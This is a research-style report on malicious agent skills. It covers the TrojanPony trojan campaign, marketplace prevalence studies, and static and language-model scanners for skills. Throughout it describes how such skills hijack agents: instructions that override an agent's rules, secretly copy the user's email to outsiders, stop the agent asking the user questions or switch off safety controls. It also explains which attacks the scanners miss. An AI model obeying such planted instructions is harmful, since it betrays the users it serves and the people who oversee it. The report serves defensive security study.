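On 26 November 2026, AIR reported a criminal campaign that it named TrojanPony. Since July, an attacker had been publishing "improved" copies of popular skills and plugins for coding agents, such as ponytail and andrej-karpathy-skills. The copies worked like the originals, but on Windows they also ran a bundled program that installed a trojan called MopsStealer. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the trojan weakened Windows' built-in antivirus,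 survived restarts and downloaded further components, including one that stole credentials.

Unlike most ClawHavoc skills, these did not rely on persuading the user to download something separately. Depending on the copy, the malware ran when the user installed the skill or when the agent used it.

AIR counted 487 public repositories that still contained the malware on 26 November. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the breakdown in *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026):

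- 413 were forks of the malicious skills (a fork is a copy of a repository under another account)
- 51 were connected to a fake PC version of the game GTA VI
- 20 were legitimate repositories that the attacker had hijacked
- three were for fraudulent AI desktop apps

Most of the repositories are copies of the same few projects, and bots made 50 of the copies of the fake game. The total is therefore not a count of distinct malicious skills. It also doesn't show how many computers were infected. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars (GitHub's version of "likes") between them, but AIR's researchers suspected that someone had inflated the figure.

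The hijacked repositories point to at least one real victim. All 20 belonged to the same developer, and one had 3,300 stars. The attacker used a stolen access token to add the malware and an automated task that sent the repositories' stored secrets to a Telegram chat. One stolen token could thus expose people who trusted that developer's code, even if they had never installed a fake skill.

The attacker's original account was gone by the time AIR published its report, but the forks and a listing on skills.sh remained. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that on 29 November skills.sh still offered the fake ponytail skill, with an install command and passing results from three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk. Snyk had exposed the fake ClawHub tool in February.

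The trojan installs itself elsewhere on the computer, so deleting the skill does not remove it. AIR advises anyone who installed one of the copies on Windows to wipe the machine and then replace every password and token that was on it, using a clean device.

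## How common are vulnerable and malicious skills?

Roughly a quarter of public skills have some recognised weakness. Malicious skills are much rarer. Studies in which people checked the results mostly put them at 0.1% to 2% of a marketplace. The share was far higher on ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign, when Koi found 341 malicious skills, 12% of all skills on the site.

The first figure comes from Liu and colleagues' December 2025 survey. A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues searched the same two marketplaces only for malicious skills (*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, 2026). Yang and colleagues rechecked the 157 skills from this companion study. Chen, Zhang and colleagues looked only for skills that expose passwords, API keys and other credentials (*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, 2026). Three more audits focused on ClawHub: Snyk's ToxicSkills study (2026),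 the research paper *ClawdPwned*, and Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills*. The table adds two larger or more recent studies.

| Study | Date | Marketplace | Sample | What it counted | How it checked | Rate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Liu and colleagues | Dec 2025 | skills.rest, SkillsMP | 31,132 | Any of 14 patterns | Detector, tested on 200 hand-labelled skills | 26.1% (5.2% high severity) |
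| *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* | Jan 2026 | skills.rest, SkillsMP | 98,380 | Malicious skills | Sandbox runs, then two reviewers | 0.16% (157) |
| Snyk, scanner results | Feb 2026 | ClawHub, skills.sh | 3,984 | Any issue; critical issues | Scanner only | 36.8%; 13.4% |
| Snyk, confirmed cases | Feb 2026 | ClawHub | Some of the flagged skills | Malicious skills | Human review | 76 skills |
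| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | ClawHub | 2,556 | Likely malicious skills | Audit against an OWASP risk list | 1.9% (49) |
| Chen and colleagues | Feb 2026 | SkillsMP | 17,022 | Skills that leak credentials | Sandbox runs, then three reviewers | 3.1% (520) |
| Tencent | Apr 2026 | ClawHub | Nearly 50,000 | Access, outside links, danger signs | Scanner | No malicious rate |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 2026 | LobeHub, ClawHub, skills.sh | 134,934 | Malicious skills | Two reviewers, 359 flagged skills | 0.1% (131) |
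| Pandey and colleagues | Jul–Aug 2026 | SkillsMP, ClawHub | 6,309 | Malicious or suspicious skills | Model verdicts, human review unfinished | 5.4% (338) |

Two of these studies contain inconsistent figures. *ClawdPwned* reports that 92.4% of its 49 malicious skills disclosed sensitive information, but no whole number of skills out of 49 gives that percentage. Tencent reports that 27,818 skills, or 74.6% of its sample, request network access, which implies a sample of about 37,000.

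### Why the rates differ so much

The 5.2% and 0.16% figures come from the same two marketplaces, a month apart. Liu and colleagues counted a skill towards the 5.2% if their detector found a high-severity pattern. The companion study required evidence of what the skill did. Its static checks reduced 98,380 skills to 4,287 candidates, 762 of those did something suspicious in a sandbox, and two reviewers agreed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of the total.

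The figure of 157 is meant as a minimum, and the true number is hard to estimate. The team rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates it had not confirmed. Only 1.9% were attacks that the sandbox had missed, but 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the 60-second test. The team did not establish how many of these triggers were hostile. If all of them were, the malicious share would be around 4%. If only the 95 that Yang and colleagues upheld are counted, the share would be 0.1%.

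Snyk's scanner found problems of any severity in 1,467 skills, or 36.8% of the sample. Snyk called these "malicious payloads" in its headline, but they include skills that read web pages or social media posts. Reading this content could expose an agent to prompt injection, but it may be the whole purpose of the skill. Snyk also put prompt injection at 36% in the headline, while its results show it in 2.6% of ClawHub skills.

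Snyk's staff confirmed 76 skills as malicious, about a nineteenth of the headline number. The count is incomplete because the team lacked time to review every flagged skill, according to *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), the technical report on the scan. The 76 skills also came from a historical copy of ClawHub, so dividing 76 by 3,984 gives only a rough minimum of 1.9%.

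Hardcoded secrets, such as an API key left in a script, show a similar gap. Snyk's scanner flagged them in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, while Chen and colleagues confirmed them in 107 of 17,022 SkillsMP skills, or 0.6%. The marketplaces and definitions differ, but probably not enough to explain a factor of 17. Even the share of skills flagged depends heavily on the scanner. When five scanners checked the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh, only 33 were flagged by all five, according to *Context Matters* (2026).

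Many of the higher rates also count careless mistakes together with malicious skills. Nearly half of the skills that Liu and colleagues flagged had only low-severity patterns, such as unpinned dependencies. Of the 520 skills that Chen and colleagues found leaking credentials, 437 did so through developer carelessness and 83 were malicious. Most of the careless leaks (352) were in printed output such as debugging messages. Developers often print credentials this way when testing a script on their own machine, but a skill's printed output goes into the agent's conversation.

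Pandey and colleagues found risky exposure in 49.0% of listings and, measured separately, a malicious or suspicious verdict in 5.4%. They note that the second figure is close to Liu and colleagues' 5.2%, but call this weak evidence. It is weak because both figures rest largely on automated judgments, and Pandey and colleagues' figure includes published attack tools.

The choice of marketplace seems to matter less, at least for the rate of confirmed malicious skills. The companion study found a rate of 0.08% on skills.rest and 0.19% on SkillsMP. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* reports 0.08% for LobeHub, 0.16% for ClawHub and no cases among 2,512 skills from skills.sh. Pandey and colleagues found a higher rate of threats on SkillsMP than on ClawHub, but the two rates were almost equal before they added another 1,500 ClawHub listings.

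Timing probably matters more. The share of ClawHub skills found to be malicious was 12% during ClawHavoc and 0.16% in a later study, but the two figures come from different methods, and the later study used a deliberately cautious detector. Still, ClawHub had removed hundreds of malicious skills in between and had grown about tenfold.

### What the snapshots miss

A count of a live marketplace leaves out skills that have already disappeared. If malicious skills disappear faster than others, the remaining skills look safer than the ones people were installing. Liu and colleagues warn that this *survivorship bias* may affect their survey, which excluded the 7,353 entries with missing repositories.

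If the missing skills were twice as likely as the others to have a high-severity pattern, including them would raise the 5.2% to about 6.2%. The bias would have to be much stronger than that to change the estimate substantially.

Marketplaces removed 147 of the companion study's 157 confirmed malicious skills within 30 days of hearing about them. Anyone who repeated the study after that would have missed nearly all of them.

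None of these rates measures a user's chance of installing a bad skill, because people don't choose skills at random. Snyk told readers that a skill installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, but its scanner found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. Snyk had tuned the scanner to avoid false alarms on popular skills, so this result isn't independent proof that they are safe. Pandey and colleagues left out the most popular skills and the unused ones, so their rates don't describe a whole marketplace.

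### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Some of the 8,126 skills that Liu and colleagues flagged are harmless, and their detector missed others that are vulnerable. On 200 skills that two researchers had labelled by hand, its precision was 86.7% and its recall 82.5%. These two numbers are enough for a simple correction:

1. At 86.7% precision, about 7,045 of the 8,126 flagged skills are truly vulnerable.
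2. At 82.5% recall, those 7,045 are only 82.5% of all the vulnerable skills, so the total is 7,045 ÷ 0.825, or about 8,540.
3. That is 27.4% of the 31,132 skills.

The corrected rate is close to the original 26.1% because the false alarms and the misses nearly cancel out.

The calculation assumes that the detector performs as well on the whole collection as it did on the 200 test skills. This assumption is weakest for precision, because a larger share of flags are false alarms when vulnerable skills are rarer. In the test set, 31.5% of the skills were vulnerable, which is probably a higher share than in the full collection.

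Liu and colleagues' own correction avoids this problem by using *specificity* instead of precision. Specificity is the share of harmless skills that the detector correctly does not flag, which was 94.2%. The corrected estimate is 26.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23.1% to 30.2%.

Both corrections also assume the hand labels are correct, although some were disputed at first. "Vulnerable" keeps its broad meaning throughout, so the 27.4% includes skills whose only fault is an unpinned dependency and cannot be used to estimate how many skills are malicious.

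### What predicts a weakness

Skills that include scripts are more likely to have a weakness. Liu and colleagues' detector flagged 40.6% of them, against 24.2% of skills that contain only instructions, so the flagged share is about 1.7 times as high. Liu and colleagues describe the result as "2.12× more likely", but 2.12 is the odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, which here gives about 0.68 for skills with scripts and 0.32 for those without.

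The odds ratio for being vulnerable was 2.14 for skills of more than 500 lines and 1.58 for those with at least five dependencies. Recent maintenance made no significant difference. These comparisons are less reliable than the one for scripts because both groups in each comparison have a rate above the overall 26.1%, which is impossible if the two groups make up the whole collection. The figures may come from a smaller sample with a higher proportion of vulnerable skills.

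Scripts don't necessarily make a skill less safe. Skills with scripts tend to do more complicated work, and they give a detector more code to match against. Avoiding scripts also offers little protection against malicious skills, since 84.2% of the flaws that the companion study labelled in such skills were in SKILL.md.

A skill's popularity is not a reliable sign that it is safe. Liu and colleagues found a lower rate of weaknesses in repositories with more than 100 stars (35.2% against 46.1%), but Pandey and colleagues found that risky exposure rose with popularity on both marketplaces they studied, perhaps because widely used skills do more. Malicious skills were somewhat rarer among the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, but not among the most starred ones on SkillsMP.

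A skill's purpose also appears to matter, but security tools distort the comparison. They were flagged at a higher rate than any other category. After allowing for legitimate tools, Liu and colleagues estimated a true rate of 21.4%, which they call above average, though it is below the 26.1% for skills overall.

They made no such allowance for system administration skills (54.5%) or skills that connect to outside services (48.3%), though many of these also have good reasons to use administrator rights or send data. The category rates overestimate the rates in the marketplaces because the sample included extra vulnerable skills. Leaving out security tools lowers the overall rate only slightly, from 26.1% to 24.8%.

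### Who writes malicious skills, and what they do

The companion study sorted most of its 157 malicious skills into two kinds. It classified 110 as Data Thieves, which download and run outside code and, in most cases, also collect credentials. Another 16 were Agent Hijackers, which use written instructions to override the agent's rules. One email skill had the agent secretly copy an outsider on the user's messages, and a Slack skill barred the agent from asking the user questions.

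Eight skills did both. Six others used the agent's own platform to attack the user, in one case by sending every request to the model through the attacker's server.

A single author was responsible for 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, or 54.1%. Each of these 85 skills imitated a different brand, and they shared 26 identical lines, including an assurance that they never transmitted credentials. Without this author's skills, the confirmed rate would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%.

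The same author's skills also affect the division into two kinds. Of the 85 skills, 83 both collected credentials and ran outside code, so at least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves must have come from this author. The study's statistical tests treat all 157 skills as separate cases, which makes the split look more firmly established than it is.

Data theft is also prominent in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, which describes 82 malicious skills that posed as ordinary tools. Of these, 35 were built mainly to steal credentials and 34 installed malware. The other 13 included skills that monitored conversations or switched off safety controls. One of the credential-stealing skills, a supposed stock-analysis tool, sent all its traffic through a server that its author controlled. Another 49 skills in the study made no attempt to hide their purpose, and some had words such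 as "stealer" in the title.

The mix of attacks a study finds depends on whose uploads it collects. Of the 703 malicious skills that *MalSkillBench* collected from ClawHub, 86.3% told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The paper attributes this high share to a few large campaigns.

Mass production of skills is common among publishers in general. Tencent found one ClawHub account that had posted 955 skills in three months, and three accounts with nearly identical names that had posted 551 between them. At that volume, one person's habits can noticeably shift a marketplace's rate of vulnerable or malicious skills, though the volume itself isn't evidence of malice.

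Weaknesses are spread across many more authors than malware is. Liu and colleagues scanned skills from 4,530 authors, and the detector flagged at least one skill from 2,891 of them (63.8%). Banning a handful of accounts could remove much of the known malware, but it would do little about the weaknesses.

Fixing a skill doesn't always fix its copies. After Chen and colleagues reported the skills with hardcoded credentials, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases, but the same credentials were still in more than 50 independent forks.

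## How does static analysis find flaws in a skill?

Static analysis takes the fewest resources of any way to check a skill, because it doesn't run the skill. This also means it can't set off any malware it finds. One of the scanners below checks 142 skills a second. Half of a skill is English prose, which makes it harder to analyze. The simplest scanners search both the prose and the scripts for known warning signs. More complex ones work out what access a skill needs, or translate its instructions into something like code and then track data from the prose into the scripts.

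### Matching patterns

SkillScan, the detector behind Liu and colleagues' December 2025 survey, starts with a list of rules. Most are regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. One rule matches any line of Python that sends data to a web address. Others match code that reads environment variables, asks for administrator rights, or downloads a script and immediately runs it. A separate list of keywords covers phrases in the prose of SKILL.md, such as those that tell the agent to ignore its earlier instructions.

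Liu and colleagues tested the rules on different skills from the ones they had used to write them. They adjusted the rules on 300 new skills, then measured performance on another 200 they had set aside.

On those 200 skills, the rules alone had 91.2% recall but only 71.4% precision. The rules ignore a line's purpose, so routine steps such as reading an environment variable cause many false alarms.

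SkillScan next runs ten small scanners from LLM Guard, an open-source library. They check for stored passwords, invisible characters, manipulative language and text that resembles encoded data. The scanners mostly flag different skills from the rules. Of the 12,847 skills flagged by either stage in the full survey, both stages flagged only 128, and the rules alone flagged 90.1%.

Finally, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) reads each flagged skill in full and accepts or rejects the finding. It needs a confidence of at least 0.6 to confirm a finding and at least 0.8 to override a rule. This stage rejected more than a third of the candidates, leaving the 8,126 skills that Liu and colleagues reported as vulnerable. On the test skills, it raised precision to 86.7% but lowered recall to 82.5% because it rejected some correct findings. It also made the results less repeatable, since three runs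 agreed on only 94.5% of verdicts.

The complete system raised eight false alarms on the 200 test skills. Four were for security tools, two were for skills that contacted a server for updates or usage statistics, and two were for skills that only showed dangerous code as an example in their documentation. The 11 vulnerable skills it missed included some that assembled an address while running, described a harmful act in innocent words, or waited for a condition before acting.

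### Why ordinary code scanners miss injected instructions

Programmers already have good tools for finding security flaws in code, so it is reasonable to ask whether skills need their own. Liu and colleagues report a comparison with three of these tools on 100 skills, half of them vulnerable:

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Recall on injected instructions |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Bandit | 91.2% | 58.0% | 0% |
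| Semgrep | 87.4% | 64.0% | 0% |
| Snyk Code | 84.8% | 68.0% | 0% |
| SkillScan | 86.0% | 82.0% | 78.6% |

The tools scored zero because they are designed to find flaws in code. Bandit breaks Python code into its grammatical parts and checks them for dangerous constructions, such as a function that runs text as code. The sentence "send the completed form to this address" has no function calls or variables for Bandit to check. Semgrep and Snyk Code cover more programming languages, but their security rules also describe mistakes in code.

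The ordinary tools matched or beat SkillScan on code-level supply-chain flaws within their scope, such as unpinned dependencies. Liu and colleagues recommend using both kinds of scanner together.

The exact percentages in the table are doubtful. According to another appendix of the same paper, no such comparison took place, apart from an informal test on 50 skills. The precision figures also don't fit the test set. Bandit's recall of 58% means it found 29 of the 50 vulnerable skills. With two false alarms its precision would be 93.5%, and with three 90.6%, so it cannot be 91.2%. The other three rows have the same problem. The 0% for injected instructions is more believable, because Bandit also found none in the informal test and the tools' design explains why.

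### Adding up weak signals

A single match often means little. Plenty of harmless skills read a credential, encode some data or contact a server, but fewer do all three in a row. SkillsMetric, which Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsMetric*, describe, therefore scores a skill in five stages and adds up the results:

| Stage | What raises the score | Weight |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Pattern density | Many dangerous commands for the length of the text | 0.15 |
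| Statistical anomaly | Text that is unusually random, as encoded or encrypted data tends to be | 0.20 |
| Dataflow taint | A chain from a sensitive source, through a step such as encoding, to a sink such as an upload | 0.30 |
| Import anomaly | An unusual combination of software packages | 0.15 |
| Capability mismatch | Code that does things SKILL.md doesn't mention | 0.10 |

The total runs from 0 to 100. It includes a bonus of 5 points if two stages find something and 10 points if three or more do. The statistical stage doesn't count towards the bonus, because it tends to react to the same text as pattern density. SkillsMetric flags any skill that scores 25 or more.

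Suppose a skill scores 80 for dataflow taint, 40 for import anomaly and nothing elsewhere. The weighted sum is 0.30 × 80 + 0.15 × 40 = 30, and the bonus raises it to 35, so SkillsMetric flags the skill. Without the unusual imports, the total would be 24, below the threshold of 25. Dataflow taint is the only stage that can reach the threshold by itself. A maximum score for pattern density contributes only 15 points, so an attack that leaves only one kind of trace is hard to catch this way.

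Chen, Ji and colleagues tested the system on 2,266 skills. They sampled 2,000 from a public collection and treated these as harmless. They made the other 266 themselves, mostly by inserting an attack into a real skill. The AUC was 0.93, so a randomly chosen malicious skill would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 93% of the time.

AUC measures how well the scores rank skills, but a marketplace also has to pick a cut-off. The usual measure at a given cut-off is F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). SkillsMetric's F1 was 73.4% in cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and tests on each in turn, but 62.9% in a single run on the whole set with the cut-off at 25. Recall was about 62% both times, but precision fell from 89.4% to 63.4%. False alarms among the 2,000 harmless skills rose from roughly 20 to 96, and the paper doesn't explain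 why.

The detection rate depended heavily on the type of attack:

| Attack | Detected | Rate |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Data exfiltration | 26 of 28 | 93% |
| Persistence (effects that outlast the skill) | 7 of 11 | 64% |
| Prompt injection | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Running a downloaded script | 8 of 29 | 28% |
| Destroying the user's files or settings | 0 of 11 | 0% |

Destructive skills escape detection because they use the same commands as harmless ones. A form-filling skill may delete the temporary folder it created. A malicious version could delete the user's documents with the same command and a different folder name. Nothing leaves the computer, so there is no sink for the taint stage to find. The script needs no unusual packages and contains no encoded data. Giving every deletion a high score would flag many ordinary skills. Whether the command is harmful depends on which folder it deletes and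 whether the user wanted that, and none of the five stages measures either.

Static analysis can also miss prompt injection, since it may consist entirely of ordinary sentences. The few cases that SkillsMetric detected contained blocks of code as well.

Some of these rates are based on very few skills. A detector that caught one in five destructive skills would still miss 11 in a row about 9% of the time. But the explanation for the zero rate is convincing enough that a larger test would probably not change the rate much.

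Chen, Ji and colleagues also used SkillsMetric to score the SKILL.md files of 138,133 real skills, but not their scripts. It flagged 1.75% of the skills, and the highest scorers were mostly legitimate security tools. They suggest using the score as a fast first filter and having a language model read the flagged skills. That would help with false alarms, but it would still miss destructive skills, which score too low to be flagged.

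### Comparing access with what a skill declares

Instead of asking whether a skill resembles known attacks, a scanner can ask whether it uses more access than it admits to. SkillFortify, by Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, takes this approach. It distinguishes eight resources: files, the network, environment variables, the shell (where commands run), other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. For each resource, a skill has one of four levels of access:

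NONE ⊑ READ ⊑ WRITE ⊑ ADMIN

The symbol ⊑ means "is no greater than". ADMIN includes the power to grant access to others.

SkillFortify uses a skill's text and code to infer the level of access the skill needs. A web address implies at least READ access to the network. A request that submits or changes data, such as a web POST request, implies WRITE access. A shell command implies WRITE access to the shell, and a reference to an environment variable implies READ access to the environment.

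Consider a skill that counts the words in a document and declares only that it reads files. Its script also sends the total to the author's server with a POST request, perhaps because the author likes statistics. The comparison looks like this:

| Resource | Declared | Inferred | Violation |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Files | READ | READ | No |
| Network | NONE | WRITE | Yes |
| The other six | NONE | NONE | No |

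In Bhardwaj's notation, Cap_D(*s*)(*r*) is the access that skill *s* declares for resource *r*, and Cap_I(*s*)(*r*) is the access that SkillFortify infers. The violations are all the resources for which the inferred level is not within the declared one:

Viol(*s*) = { *r* : Cap_I(*s*)(*r*) ⋢ Cap_D(*s*)(*r*) }

The word counter is harmless, but the finding is still correct, and the skill's author could resolve it by declaring network access. A malicious author could do the same, so the comparison tests whether a skill's declaration is complete, not whether the skill is safe.

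It also needs a list of declared access to compare against, which the Agent Skills format does not require. If a skill declares nothing, SkillFortify has to rely on its catalogue of dangerous patterns, which works much like SkillScan's rules.

### What the soundness proof covers

Bhardwaj proves that the comparison is *sound*, meaning that if SkillFortify reports no violations, the skill can never exceed its declared access when it runs. This follows because the inferred access includes all the access the skill really uses, and a clean report means that the inferred access is within the declared access.

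The second step is arithmetic on the four levels, so the result depends on the first step, which holds only for behavior that SkillFortify's rules describe. Under those rules, for example, a shell command raises only the shell entry, even though the program it starts might use the network. Bhardwaj says that the theorem concerns access within this model and doesn't guarantee that malware will be detected. The theorem doesn't cover deceptive names, addresses that a script builds while running, or code that a skill downloads later.

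An agent also changes a skill's commands and adds its own. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compares the code blocks in SKILL.md files with the commands that an agent issued while following them. In one run, the agent issued 93 commands across 40 skills. Only 3.2% of them appeared word for word in the file, while 60.2% were reworked versions and 36.6% were of a kind that no code block in the file contained.

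This is a serious problem for any guarantee about every possible run, but the document still has some value as evidence. In a second run of 39 skills, 14 ran commands of a kind not listed in their code blocks. For the other 25, the code blocks showed what kinds of command to expect. The comparison also left out the surrounding prose, which might have given more warning.

SkillFortify's detection results vary greatly with the test set. On 540 skills that Bhardwaj generated, half of them malicious, it had 100% precision and 92.6% recall. It easily detected most kinds of attack, but it found none of the eight skills that imitated the name of a private package, because a skill's own files don't show what other packages exist. An extra check for data that a skill encodes and then sends out added no detections.

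*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested SkillFortify on 234 skills from existing collections and ClawHub. Recall was almost the same as in Bhardwaj's test, at 91.5%, but precision fell to 57.2%. These figures imply that SkillFortify flagged 80 of the 117 harmless skills. It flagged none of the 270 harmless skills in Bhardwaj's test, but he had generated those to contain no malicious patterns. He named this as the main doubt about his result, since legitimate skills routinely run commands and use the network.

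### Turning prose and scripts into one program

Zhao and colleagues built their own scanner, SCS, to find attacks that become visible only when a skill's instructions and code are examined together. Their example is a skill for editing presentations. Its SKILL.md tells the agent to run a backup script after every edit, which sounds sensible. The script sends whatever file it receives to a fixed outside address, which might be legitimate if the user wants to share the file. Together, they send every edited presentation to a stranger. SkillFortify classed the skill as harmless. The address contains the name of SkillJect, a research project on attacks of this kind, so the skill may have been a test sample.

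SCS first has a language model translate the instructions into calls to a small set of functions. Each function stands for one basic action, such as reading a file or running a script. The first steps of the form-filling skill might become:

```
form = read_file("tax-form.pdf")
fields = run_script("scripts/list_fields.py", form)
answers = user_input("Ask for anything missing")
```

The names on the left show explicitly that the script receives the contents of the tax form. In the original prose, a reader has to infer this from the words "the user's file".

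The model can make mistakes when it translates, so SCS checks the result with ordinary code. It rejects any line that uses a function outside the set, gives a function the wrong number of inputs, or uses a name that no earlier line has defined, and the model then has to correct that line. SCS also keeps a list of everything defined so far, so that a phrase such as "the downloaded file" in a later step refers to the right item.

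Next, SCS analyses the scripts and joins both parts into one *program dependence graph*. Each point in the graph is an operation, and each link shows that one operation depends on another. A path can start at an instruction in SKILL.md, enter a script and end at the line that sends data out.

Every piece of data in the graph carries three labels:

- **Trust** runs from trusted to untrusted, according to where the data came from.
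- **Sensitivity** runs from public to secret.
- **Capability** records the operations that produced the data, such as a file read or the decoding of hidden text.

When an operation combines two pieces of data, the result gets the less trusted label, the higher sensitivity and the capabilities of both. SCS repeats this through the graph until the labels stop changing, then applies fixed rules. One rule reports possible theft when sensitive data reaches an operation that sends it over the network. This rule could trace the path from the instruction to the upload if `list_fields.py` uploaded the form, but it would find nothing if the script only printed the names of blank fields.

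The rule works only if SCS identifies the form as sensitive. It can recognise a well-known location for login keys, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not recognise private data in a file with an uninformative name. SCS also relies on a list of supported operations, including 191 Python functions, and can miss attacks that use other operations.

To test the translation step, Zhao and colleagues took 400 instructions from different ClawHub skills and had two people mark what a correct translation must contain. Each of five language models translated between 92.5% and 94.5% of the instructions correctly. That is good for a single instruction, but if errors were independent, a skill with ten instructions would be translated without error only about half the time. Many of those errors would not affect the verdict, however.

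### How well SCS performed

The main test used the same 234 skills, 117 of them malicious. Averaged over the five models, SCS had a precision of 80.2%, a recall of 95.2% and an F1 of 86.9%. It missed about six malicious skills and wrongly flagged about 28 harmless ones.

The closest competitor was A.I.G, an open-source scanner that relies more directly on a language model's judgment. Its average F1 was 82.9%. Nearly all of SCS's lead comes from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, with which A.I.G's F1 dropped to 67.0%. With GPT-5.4, A.I.G did slightly better than SCS. SCS's main advantages are therefore that its accuracy depends less on the choice of model and that it processes about a quarter as much text.

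Some of the "malicious" labels may be open to dispute. Zhao and colleagues drew partly on a collection of 157 skills labeled malicious, and Yang and colleagues upheld that label for only 95 of what appear to be the same 157. Zhao and colleagues checked every skill in their final set by hand, though.

They then ran SCS on 66,157 skills collected from ClawHub on 20 April 2026, and it flagged 2,473. After running these in a test environment and reviewing the evidence by hand, they confirmed 627 as malicious, about a quarter of those flagged and 0.9% of the whole collection. Nobody checked the skills that SCS had passed, so the audit doesn't measure how many malicious ones SCS missed.

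Two publishers were responsible for 552 of the 627 malicious skills. The other 75 make up 0.11% of the collection. One of the two publishers had 354 skills, the same number that Antiy counted for the busiest ClawHavoc account. Much of this malware was therefore probably already known. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in ClawHub's registry.

### Looking for a missing safeguard

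A skill can be dangerous because of something its author left out. *Semia* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet. Its instructions require approval for transfers to outside wallets but let transfers between agents go through immediately. The agent also reads messages from other agents, so one of them could ask for money and the skill's rules would allow the payment. A scanner couldn't find this flaw by matching malicious code or tracing stolen files, because there are none.

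The Semia scanner checks whether input from an untrusted source can reach a high-impact action, such as running a command or signing a transaction, without passing an approval step. It describes the skill as a list of simple facts, such as "an outside message can trigger this action" and "this action signs a transaction". It then applies eleven fixed rules to find dangerous combinations of these facts, and reports the path for each one so that the developer can see where an approval step is missing.

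A language model writes the facts, and it may leave out a safeguard or invent one. Semia therefore checks that the facts fit together, turns them back into English and compares the result with the original skill. If the two differ too much, the model rewrites the facts. These repeated attempts raised F1 from 86.6% to 90.6% on 541 expert-labelled skills, with a final precision of 84.5% and recall of 97.7%. The code is open source, according to RiemaLabs' project page, *Semia* (2026).

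In a larger scan of 13,728 public skills, Semia found at least one critical risk in more than half. This share is far above the rates of malicious skills because an honest skill can also count if it acts on outside content without asking first. Semia also assumes that the output of any action can influence every other action, since all output ends up in the model's context. That assumption is realistic, but it makes dangerous paths easier to find. The maintainers of OpenClaw's registry confirmed 17 previously unknown flaws that an attacker could exploit, which is firmer evidence than the overall rate.

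Semia checks whether a skill contains an approval step, but Wen and colleagues do not establish whether the agent will obey it. A skill's author could remove a warning about the wallet by adding "ask the user before every transfer", and the agent might still not ask. Semia recognises only four kinds of gate: human approval, a confirmation prompt, a list of permitted items and a spending limit. Its analysis leaves out other guardrails, such as the form-filling skill's rule "never overwrite the original".

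## What does review by a language model add?

Many scanners use a language model to compare a skill's instructions with its stated purpose, because there are too many skills for people to review. For example, an instruction to email every completed form to a fixed address is normal in a skill that an accounting firm wrote for its own staff, but it is theft in a public skill that offers only to fill in forms. A rule that matches text has to treat the two alike.

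Models are much slower than rules and usually cost money for each skill they review. A common design is therefore *staged triage*, in which a model reads only the skills that cheaper checks have flagged, as in SkillScan.

### Three layers of review

*SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) describes a triage system with three layers. The first layer applies about 60 text patterns, counts risky operations in the scripts, compares the skill's name with those of the 100 most popular skills to catch imitations, and measures how urgent the language in SKILL.md is. Each skill gets a score from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.3 passes as safe.

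The second layer puts four separate questions to a model, because a model that gives one overall verdict can overlook a particular kind of threat:

| Question | Weight |
| :- | :- |
| Do the instructions match the stated purpose? | 0.35 |
| Does the skill need the access it asks for? | 0.25 |
| Does it conceal anything or bypass safety checks? | 0.25 |
| Do the scripts and commands match SKILL.md? | 0.15 |

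The model answers each question with a risk score from 0 to 1. If the weighted total is at least 0.4, the skill goes to the third layer. A high score on one question is not enough, because even the first question, which has the largest weight, adds at most 0.35. For example, the skill auto-updater-nlt3m scored 0.95 on the last question because it contained instructions to run outside programs while its own script folder was empty, but this added only 0.14 to its total.

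In the third layer, three models from different companies vote on whether a skill is malicious or safe. If they disagree, each receives the others' evidence and they vote again. The system classifies the skill as malicious if at least two models vote that way. If only two vote "safe", it holds the skill for a person to decide.

Hou and Yang tested the layers on 390 hand-checked skills, of which 55 were malicious:

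| Layers used | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged | Precision | Recall |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| First only | 55 | 106 | 34.2% | 100% |
| First and second | 55 | 28 | 66.3% | 100% |
| All three | 52 | 5 | 91.2% | 94.5% |

The first layer's perfect recall is weak evidence of how well it would detect new malicious skills, because Hou and Yang chose the 0.3 cut-off knowing that the lowest-scoring malicious skill in the same test set scored 0.35.

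The vote removed 23 false alarms but also cleared three malicious skills. The third layer clears a skill only when all three models agree, so all three must have wrongly judged each of those skills safe. Evidently, using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they make different mistakes. Requiring agreement did help with a web-scraping skill that had a misleading description. Two models voted "safe", so a simple majority would have cleared it.

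In a smaller test, Hou and Yang ran the system on 52 packages for Feishu, a workplace platform from ByteDance. The rules flagged 14 packages, and the model cleared 13 of them. Some of the cleared packages contained ordinary timestamps that resembled the trigger for a delayed attack. Another quoted a prompt injection in its documentation as an example of what to block.

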